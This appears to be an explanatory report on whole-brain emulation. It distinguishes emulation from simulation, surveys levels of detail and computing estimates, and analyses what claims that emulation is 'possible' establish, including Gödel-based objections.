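# Whole-brain emulation: the case that it is not known to be impossible, and why that does not say when it will be achieved

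## What is whole-brain emulation, and in what senses could it be possible?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain's workings into a computer model that behaves like the original brain, and for the same internal reasons. Science fiction writers usually call it uploading. Nobody has done it for any animal, even a worm with only 302 nerve cells. Neuroscientists would like a brain they can experiment on freely, and some people hope for a copy of themselves that outlives the body. Much of the vocabulary goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

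Researchers who favour whole-brain emulation often say that it is possible, or at least that no known principle forbids it. How informative this claim is depends on what they mean by "whole-brain emulation" and "possible", and writers differ considerably on both.

Neurons are the cells that do most of a brain's signalling. Each one receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and think much of learning consists of them. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Schons's *Building Brains on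 a Computer* puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, the mouse's at 70 million and the fruit fly's at 140,000.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

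Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from whatever physical trace the brain keeps, or report that there is none. The contrast is not quite this clean, since people also invent memories, and a good emulation would invent the same ones as its original. A better language model would not solve the problem, because the diary contains too little information and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

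Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition of emulation. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t. One rule, f, turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule, g, turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). The model has its own state, X(t), and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it tracks the brain within a tolerance, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model with the wrong internal dynamics is therefore not an emulation, even if its G produces the right behaviour.

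Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs diverge. No model could follow such a system for long, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something that the original brain might have done.

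*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from March 2026, compares a weather simulation with a program that emulates an old Nintendo console. The simulation predicts next week's weather fairly well but then becomes inaccurate, because its approximations are coarser than the processes in the real atmosphere. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's hardware, so the games behave as they did on the original machine.

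A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a run on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer with 86 billion simulated neurons, the number in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, and this one does. But its wiring comes from diffusion tensor imaging, a type of MRI that shows bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. Its synapses also lack plasticity, because its developers think the biological evidence is too limited to specify the rules for how synapses change.

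A model called a "digital twin" is not necessarily a whole-brain emulation either. Stanford University announced one in November 2026, an AI model that the team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields and cannot resolve single neurons. A network could learn to predict such scans very well without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron.

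### The three tasks

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to record its activity, map its structure, and then use the results to build and run a model.

Recording takes place in a living animal. Researchers insert electrodes that pick up spikes, or they engineer neurons to carry a protein that glows when the cell is active and film the glow through a microscope. Electrodes are fast but reach few cells, while filming captures far more cells but is usually too slow to show every spike.

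Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The model represents each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. Modellers tune these until the digital neurons fire like the recorded ones. They can then test the model against recordings they did not use for tuning, or give it a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

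A wiring diagram alone leaves out much of what an emulation needs. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that synapses that look alike can behave differently, because their effect depends on which proteins are there and how they are arranged. Recordings alone don't determine the parameters either, since many different settings can produce the same activity. The paper proposes learning to translate molecular images of tissue into parameters, using samples in which somebody has measured both. Nobody yet has such paired data on the necessary scale.

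The gap matters more for emulating humans than for emulating worms. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, whereas fixed tissue can be preserved for as long as the imaging takes. A team emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure.

### Levels of detail

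Every model leaves something out. Sandberg and Bostrom, adapting a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala, list eleven levels of detail, from coarsest to finest. The last column gives their rough 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract modules that process information, as in classic AI | no estimate |
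| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | no estimate |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Neurons that spike, with changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Electrical state inside each neuron: ion channels, currents, voltages | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
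| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | The location of those complexes within the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate |

Modelling the brain at a finer level takes more computing but less understanding, because physicists know the mechanics of molecules far better than anyone knows what a brain region computes. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the consensus fell on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. A poll of one small workshop is weak evidence, and the consensus covers a wide range, since level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4. Stopping at any of these levels also assumes scale separation, which means that a modeller can average or omit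 the finer details without changing what the brain does.

Because emulation is defined relative to a chosen level, a model that matched only the signals passing between brain regions would technically count as an emulation at level 2. To prevent this, Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sets minimum requirements: a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. These correspond to roughly level 5 or finer on the roadmap's scale.

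### Three goals

Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria separate three goals that popular accounts of uploading tend to treat as one. A generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species, without being a copy of any individual. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. A conscious continuation has experiences and is also the original person, or at least that person survives in it. Sandberg and Bostrom rightly use separate criteria for consciousness and identity in this last goal, because a copy could be conscious and still be a new person. If the original person is still alive, for example, it is hard to see how she and the copy could both be her.

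The evidence needed depends on the goal. Modellers could assemble a generic brain from data on many animals. To emulate an individual, they need a map of that one brain and, ideally, recordings from it as well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such matched datasets as exceptionally rare even in animals. Whether a copy continues a person is partly a philosophical question, which both the 2008 roadmap and the 2025 report leave aside. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) is sceptical about emulation but grants that it could succeed without preserving personal identity, if the aim were to create an artificial intelligence and not to make anyone immortal.

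Some definitions include the more ambitious goals. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) describes a model of a human brain with "thoughts, feelings, memories, and skills intact". Under that definition, anyone who doubts that a computer could have feelings must also doubt that emulation is possible, even if they have given no reason to doubt that a computer could run a generic working brain.

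The same confusion led to a public dispute in March 2026, when the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A few days later, the company called its virtual fly "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a model without a particular individual's memories or synaptic strengths is a generic model and not an upload.

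### Five claims about possibility

"Possible" also has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives two examples: nothing can travel faster than light, and one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour. The first is true because of a law of nature, the second only because nobody has built a fast enough plane. People also call something possible when they merely cannot rule it out, as in "it might rain tomorrow". Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains as what may be true given, for example, what one knows.

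Applied to emulation, these senses and two forecasts give five claims, weakest first:

1. Emulation is not known to be impossible. It is compatible with everything that people now know.
2. Emulation is physically possible. The actual laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone knows those laws.
3. Emulation is feasible. People could in fact have the resources and methods for it.
4. People will probably do it at some time.
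5. People will probably do it by a given year.

People can mean different things when they say whole-brain emulation is possible, and a weaker claim can be true when a stronger one is false. The weakest claim is that we know of nothing that rules it out, but there may be an obstacle we haven't discovered. A stronger claim is that the laws of physics allow it, although we might still lack the means to do it. Even if we had the means, we might choose not to use them. And even if we will very probably build an emulation eventually, it may be unlikely by any particular date.

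Emulation could be physically possible but very far from feasible. If a brain model had to follow individual molecules, it would need the table's 10⁴³ operations per second. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for each kilogram of a computer that uses single atoms as bits. At that limit, a computer of about one tonne could run the emulation, but people might never be able to build it.

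### The two-factor formula

A forecast has to answer whether people can do the thing at all and, if they can, how soon. Nobody completes an infeasible project, so the two answers multiply:

**P(done by year t) = P(feasible) × P(done by t, given feasible)**

In a made-up example, someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that emulation is feasible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that people will achieve it by 2080. The chance of emulation by 2080 is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 per cent. A later date raises only the second probability, so the result can never exceed 60 per cent. If this person thought emulation less than 50 per cent likely to be feasible, there would be no year by which success was more likely than not.

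Published dates often give only the second factor. Sandberg's model gives a 50 per cent chance of emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives". It leaves out the chance that brains are not computable or that some other key assumption is false, which Sandberg writes "cannot be estimated". Others tend to omit the condition when they quote the number. Mandelbaum reports it as 50 per cent confidence that emulation will arise by 2064. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the same odds and date with a caveat about the level of detail but none about feasibility, and attributes them to the 2008 roadmap instead of the 2014 model. Multiplying by the invented 60 per cent lowers the chance of emulation before 2064 from 50 per cent to 30.

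## Why do some researchers say that no known principle rules it out?

Researchers who think emulation is possible rarely try to prove the assumptions about the brain that Sandberg's forecast relies on. More often, they point out that no discovery has contradicted those assumptions.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why people could not build a computer simulation of one person's brain that behaves just like the original. They reason that a brain is a physical object whose state changes over time, that scientists can measure that state and describe the changes mathematically, and that a computer can then calculate them. They know that others dispute this, but because their paper is about how to test emulations, they set the critics aside and adopt as an axiom that emulation is feasible and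 that somebody will eventually do it. That is reasonable in a paper about testing, but it means that nobody can cite the paper as evidence that emulation is feasible.

Many specialists hold similar views. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it is that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median answer was 90 per cent, and respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to have it. They put the chance that anyone will ever create such a system lower, at 73 per cent. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that work on digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many believers. They also asked about experience, not emulation, so someone who expects conscious chatbots could answer 90 per cent and still think that nobody can copy a brain.

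### The argument in four premises

Most of the argument's premises come from a list of assumptions in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The grades in brackets are this report's rough judgement of the evidence.

1. **Dependence** (established). A brain's behaviour and mental capacities depend on its physical state and on how that state changes.
2. **Computability** (plausible). A computer can work out those changes so closely that its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.
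3. **Scale separation and measurement** (open). The part of the state that matters is finite, and coarse enough for somebody to measure.
4. **Computing power** (plausible). The laws of physics allow a computer large enough to run the model.

If all four premises are true, emulation is physically possible. But knowing of nothing that contradicts them shows only that emulation is not known to be impossible.

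### Dependence on the brain

Strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol change what people can think and do by changing the brain. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible, accept this. They describe their position as a version of strict materialism and cite the effects of psychoactive drugs to support their case.

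Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or fixed by the physical. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "convenient but not necessary", because on some non-physicalist theories an emulation would have a mind too. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum similarly sees no reason to rule out emulation before looking at the evidence, unless the mind lies outside the physical realm altogether. Minds need only supervene on the physical, meaning that two people could not differ mentally without also differing physically. This removes an objection but gives no reason to expect success, and Mandelbaum himself is sceptical, partly because a copied wiring diagram might lack conscious experience.

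An emulation with experiences like the original's would also require multiple realizability, the assumption that the same mental state can occur in different materials, such as cells and silicon. Sandberg and Bostrom need this assumption only for that goal, and think that a generic or individual emulation, judged by its activity and behaviour, requires no strong metaphysical assumptions.

They do assume that a modeller can leave out most of the body. The model probably has to include the spinal cord, because some learning happens there. The spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, so including it would add little to the computation. An emulation with a generic spinal cord might spend what felt like months more or less paralysed while it relearned how to move.

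### Computability and the Church–Turing thesis

Most mathematical functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem. No step-by-step procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. So we cannot assume that a brain does only computable things.

Sandberg and Bostrom base their answer on the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1930s, the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing set out to define precisely what a step-by-step procedure is. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. The thesis is that such a machine can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by rote with pencil and paper. Turing offered several arguments for this but found them "rather unsatisfactory mathematically", as Nielsen recounts in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*.

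The Church-Turing thesis is about procedures, such as the one a person follows in long division. A thunderstorm isn't following a procedure, and it is not obvious that a brain is either, so the thesis alone does not settle what a computer can simulate. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system, which is roughly any system that could exist with finite resources. Classical physics and the Turing machine do not satisfy this principle, because classical quantities vary continuously and the machine works in discrete steps, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer.

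Nielsen weakens what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle so that it only requires simulations to be arbitrarily accurate, not perfect. That is enough for emulation, where the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's noise. Quantum computers can run some simulations far faster than ordinary computers can, but they do not expand what computers can simulate in principle.

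Landgrebe and Smith describe how people apply the principle to the brain. The argument is that the brain is a finitely realizable physical system whose state evolves according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) gives the change in a closed system over a time t, where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and interactions. The conclusion is that a universal quantum computer can simulate the brain to any accuracy.

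Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. In an earlier essay, *Interesting problems*, Nielsen knew of no seriously proposed physical theory that violates it, but he also knew of no proof that it holds for the two leading theories, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics. A proof is difficult partly because physicists still lack a theory that joins quantum mechanics to gravity. This gap probably doesn't matter for brains, because the cases that worry Nielsen, such as evaporating black holes, don't arise in them.

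Mathematics alone cannot prove that brains are computable, because that depends on the laws of physics. According to Deutsch (2008), in *What is Computation?*, the known laws refer only to computable functions, but nature could have been different. If the laws of motion had depended on whether some program halts, people could have built machines that compute what no Turing machine can. The general postulates of quantum theory do not exclude this. They require only that a closed system evolve in a "unitary" way, roughly without losing information, and one can write down a unitary evolution that would solve the halting problem. Nobody has ever observed such an evolution in nature. The evidence that brains are computable is good, but the claim is empirical and could turn out to be false.

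### Why noise helps

People often doubt that a digital computer could emulate a brain, because brains are analog. An analog device with perfectly precise quantities could, in theory, compute things that a Turing machine cannot. But heat jostles the molecules in a neuron and synapses often fail to transmit, so any information in the hundredth decimal place of a voltage would be lost.

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate how many bits a computer needs to store a varying signal. With M bits, the signal exceeds the rounding error by about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or six decibels per bit, so each additional bit halves the error. Field potentials, the voltages that an electrode picks up from a patch of tissue, fluctuate by millivolts against background noise of tens of microvolts. Dividing a few millivolts into steps of ten microvolts gives a few hundred steps, which eight or nine bits can represent.

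Randomness is not much of a problem either. A program can replace the brain's noise with random numbers that have the right statistics, unless what looks like noise is really a signal. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, gives both analog processing and noise more weight than the roadmap does, and expects a replica to diverge from its original. It probably would, but two perfect biological copies of a brain would also diverge from each other, and the roadmap's definition of emulation does not require an exact match.

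### What "given enough time and memory" concedes

In an article published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible because a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". His argument sets no limit on how much time and memory the program might need.

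Very few neuroscientists believe that thinking depends on quantum information in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. If it did, and each microtubule stored a single quantum bit, Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a brain would hold about 10¹⁶ quantum bits, and an ordinary computer would need around 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to emulate it. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The brain would still be computable in Turing's sense, because a Turing machine's tape never runs out. Sandberg and Bostrom accept more generally that even if the physical version of the thesis is true, it does not show that anyone could carry out the computation in practice.

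The principle implies that some program matches a given brain, but it doesn't help a modeller find that program. Landgrebe and Smith build their case on this. They claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, though they don't claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. For a human brain, the quantum formula would require H and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings the brain keeps exchanging energy and information with. Emulation would be hopeless if it needed all of that, and whether it does depends on scale separation.

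### Scale separation and measurement

A programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip because the program depends only on whether each voltage counts as a one or a zero. Sandberg and Bostrom also give the example of a laser, whose beam physicists can model accurately without tracking its atoms. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too.

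It isn't clear which of these the brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Some parts of a synapse contain so few molecules of certain kinds that a chance encounter can determine whether a chain of reactions starts. Small events do have large effects, then, but scale separation could still hold. If the molecular events are like rolls of dice, a modeller can replace them with random numbers that have the same odds. Separating the scales would be much harder if the exact arrangement of molecules held information that the brain uses.

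Linssen and Koene describe a molecular detail that seems to affect thinking. The COMT gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory. An emulation with no dopamine chemistry would miss this difference between people, but a model might capture it with one adjustable number for how fast dopamine breaks down. Linssen and Koene point out that modellers have no established rule for deciding how much detail to include. For example, nobody can say how many compartments a model should divide a neuron into.

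Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if no scale separation exists, emulation is infeasible. They think that a model of every atom would very likely be detailed enough, but such a model would be almost impossible to fill with data. Their 2008 estimates show how the task grows at finer levels:

| Level | What the model has to contain | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 |
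| 5. Electrical state | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances each | 1 million |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁶ compartments with 1,000 substances each | 10 million |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules, with positions and velocities | 310 trillion |

The premises about scale separation, measurement and computing power must all be true at the same level of detail. That level has to be fine enough to preserve what the brain does and coarse enough for people to measure and compute. Nobody has shown that such a level exists, so the assumption that it does is the weakest part of the argument.

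Quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's memories depended on such a state, no scanner could transfer them to a machine and leave the original intact. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very unlikely that the brain relies on quantum computation. They cite estimates that quantum superpositions in neurons collapse about ten billion times faster than neurons normally operate.

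There is better evidence that a scan does not need to capture a brain's activity at the moment of death. People have recovered from comas, and some have survived near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped. They were still the same people afterwards, so whatever makes a person recognisable must survive in the brain's structure and chemistry. A scan that missed this activity would probably lose only the most recent memories.

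Proponents also make the task smaller by assuming what Sandberg and Bostrom call non-organicism, the idea that copying a brain requires understanding its components and how they interact, but not how the whole produces intelligence. Sandberg calls this a key assumption of the approach in a later paper that Mandelbaum quotes. It is plausible, since a technician can copy a computer program without knowing what it is for. But the technician knows that the program consists of ones and zeros, while neuroscientists do not have a complete list of the brain's components. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and they expected the number to grow. They thought an emulation would very likely need some of the undiscovered ones, though they expected adding them to be easy.

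*Replication Ethics* (2017) compares emulation with controlled nuclear fusion, where the fundamental science appears to be settled and the remaining problems are in engineering. Emulation depends on knowing which features and processes of the brain are functionally relevant, which scientists have not yet settled. Saying that no known law forbids a fusion power station is more informative than saying the same about emulation, because physicists know which laws apply and what a fusion reactor has to do.

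### Computing power

The roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain at the level of spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, a speed supercomputers passed in 2022. If that level of detail is enough, the premise about computing power is already true. Finer levels need much more, but even level 9 needs 10³⁰ operations per second, which is far below the physical limit Sandberg cites for a one-kilogram computer.

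An emulation also doesn't have to run in real time. One that took a thousand seconds to simulate a second of brain activity would need only a thousandth of the computing speed, although it could not hold a normal conversation. Physics therefore probably allows enough computing power for any level down to the ninth. Sandberg and Bostrom make the stronger assumption that people could realistically build such a computer.

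### From "not forbidden" to "achievable"

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch claims that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. Suppose the laws allowed some feat, but no amount of knowledge would ever let anyone perform it. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch thinks every regularity has an explanation, which in this case would have to be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws would then forbid the feat after all. According to Barnum's (2012) review of the book, the practical lesson is that people fail to solve problems because they fail to acquire the knowledge they need.

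If Deutsch is right, "physically possible" and "feasible" mean nearly the same thing. This is open to doubt, because "the right knowledge" might take longer to acquire than any civilisation lasts, and a feat that nobody ever has the time or materials to perform is feasible only in a very weak sense. The claim also provides no date, and Deutsch himself dismisses forecasts that depend on future discoveries as prophecy.

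There is a more basic problem for emulation. Deutsch's claim begins with what the laws of nature do not forbid, but people can report only what the known laws do not forbid, and something can be impossible before anyone knows the principle that rules it out. In 1890, a physicist could truthfully have said that no known principle ruled out travelling faster than light, because Newton's mechanics has no speed limit. Fifteen years later Einstein published special relativity, which does. Mathematics has a similar case. David Hilbert hoped for a procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true, and in the 1920s nobody knew of a reason why there couldn't be one. Church and Turing later proved that no such procedure exists.

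Deutsch can't easily ignore this gap, because he also believes that our best theories may well be false. Barnum argues that this belief undermines some of Deutsch's claims about quantum theory. It causes the same problem here, because if we may be wrong about the laws of physics, we may also be wrong about what they forbid.

### When is it evidence that nobody has found a barrier?

Despite the Hilbert case, finding no barrier can be evidence that none exists. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find a barrier if there was one. Someone who searches a small room and finds no elephant can conclude that there isn't one, but someone who only glances around it and sees no flea has learned almost nothing about whether there is one.

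A "barrier" here is any fact that makes emulation infeasible however hard people try. In a made-up example, someone starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance a barrier exists, and that if one did, research would have had a 60 per cent chance of revealing it by now. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 500 would have a barrier, and researchers would already have found it in 300 of those. Researchers haven't found one in our world, so we can rule out those 300. That leaves 200 worlds with an undiscovered barrier and 500 without any, so the probability of a barrier falls to 200/700, or about 29 per cent.

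In general, if p is the starting probability of a barrier and d the chance that research would have found it, then, assuming that researchers never report a barrier that isn't there:

**P(barrier, given that none has turned up) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

| Chance that research would have found it | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
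| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

A weak search for barriers that finds none leaves people's beliefs roughly unchanged. An optimist and a pessimist could both accept that no barrier is known and still disagree as much as before.

How well researchers have searched for a barrier depends on the kind of barrier. If neurons broke the known laws of physics in some obvious way, biophysicists would probably have noticed, since they have measured the currents and chemistry of neurons for decades. A lack of scale separation would be much harder to detect. Researchers would have to build detailed models of nervous systems and see whether they work, and nobody has yet successfully emulated any animal. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, nobody has finished one, which is roughly what we would expect if no usable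 level of detail exists, but also if the work is just difficult and few people have tried it.

As an invented example, the 500 worlds with a barrier could fall into two groups. In 100 of them, neurons use some uncomputable physics, which research would have had a 90 per cent chance of revealing. In the other 400, there is no usable level of detail, and research would have had only a 10 per cent chance of revealing that. Removing the worlds where somebody has found the barrier leaves 10 in the first group, 360 in the second and the 500 without a barrier. The probability of a barrier is now 370/870, or about 43 per cent, instead of 29. The probability of uncomputable physics fell from 10 per cent to about 1, but the probability that no usable level exists rose slightly, from 40 per cent to 41, because research eliminated only 40 of those worlds.

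Sandberg and Bostrom propose that researchers build the most detailed model they can, then simplify it step by step and watch for the point at which its behaviour noticeably changes. If a model that matched real tissue still behaved the same way without its molecular detail, that would be direct evidence for scale separation in that tissue. If every simplification changed its behaviour, researchers would have their first good reason to suspect a barrier.

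## Does any argument show that it is impossible?

Some critics argue that emulation is impossible. If any of them is right, the first factor in the two-factor formula is zero and the second doesn't matter. But critics use "impossible" loosely, and several of their arguments would show only that emulation takes a great deal of resources.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in the debate about conscious computers. It sorts fourteen objections by what each would establish if it were right, separating claims of strict impossibility from claims of practical difficulty. Some of those objections, such as the view that only living things can be conscious, do not bear on whether a computer could reproduce a brain's behaviour, but four other lines of argument do.

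### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write a sentence G in any such system that can handle simple arithmetic. G amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that G is false, which would be a contradiction. A consistent system, one that never proves a contradiction, therefore cannot prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

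The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem against the idea that a mind could be a machine:

1. A computer follows definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the computer cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
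4. So no computer is a complete model of a human mind.

If Lucas is right, brains are not computable, and an emulation of a mathematician would fail on at least one question that the mathematician gets right. Adding the Gödel sentence that the computer can't prove to its axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Even a computer that kept adding such sentences for ever would miss another one.

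Step 3 is the problem, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a small textbook system, but the system here is supposed to capture everything the person can work out. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a simulation of a whole brain would be an enormous program rather than a neat list of axioms and rules. It would take in a statement and eventually answer yes or no, and nobody could certify its consistency by reading it. If our reasoning were such a program, we should expect to be unable to see that our own Gödel sentence is true.

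Lucas knew that the argument requires us to be consistent, and that under Gödel's second theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. He answered that people can establish theirs informally, because we have to assume that we are consistent to think at all, and our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". But having to assume something is not evidence that it is true. Mathematicians can be wrong for years without noticing, and a good emulation of one would make the same mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and that nobody found the error until 1890.

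In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument. Chalmers thinks most commentators missed the better of the book's two versions, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose a mathematician knows that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She also knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so she knows that F is sound. Now add the statement "I am F" to F and call the result F′. Adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound, so she knows that F′ is sound, and hence that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it contains everything she has to reason with. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures her reasoning.

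Strictly, the argument shows at most that she could not *know* which system she is. That would still be awkward for emulation, since a successful brain scan might tell her. Chalmers, however, traces the contradiction to a different assumption, that she knows beyond doubt that she is sound. He shows that this causes trouble without any mention of computers. Let B(A) mean "I believe A". Gödel's method yields a sentence G for which she can prove

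**G ↔ not B(G)**

so that G amounts to "I do not believe G". She can then reason like this. If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it, and I would also believe that I don't, because that is what G states. My beliefs would then be contradictory. I know that they are not, so I do not believe G. But that is what G states, so G is true. At this point she believes G, and her beliefs are contradictory after all.

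The derivation requires only that the reasoner can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of her own beliefs. A being with an uncomputable mind would reach the same contradiction, so Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. Krajewski (2020) similarly accepts that Gödel's theorems imply that we cannot prove our own consistency.

A new result offers another objection to the Lucas–Penrose argument. Peano arithmetic is a standard formal system for the whole numbers, and Gödel showed that it cannot prove the single sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, constructs a procedure that takes any derivation in Peano arithmetic and produces a proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. Artemov argues that this is what Hilbert originally meant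 by consistency, and concludes that a machine can verify its own consistency and that the Lucas–Penrose argument therefore fails. This weakens the claim that machines have a special limitation. But Gödel's sentence remains unprovable in Peano arithmetic, so Lucas could still appeal to it. The older reply, that we do not know our own consistency either, is a stronger objection.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, proves this either-or claim in a formal system built to express Penrose's argument. The proof does not establish which half is true, and whole-brain emulation is compatible with the second.

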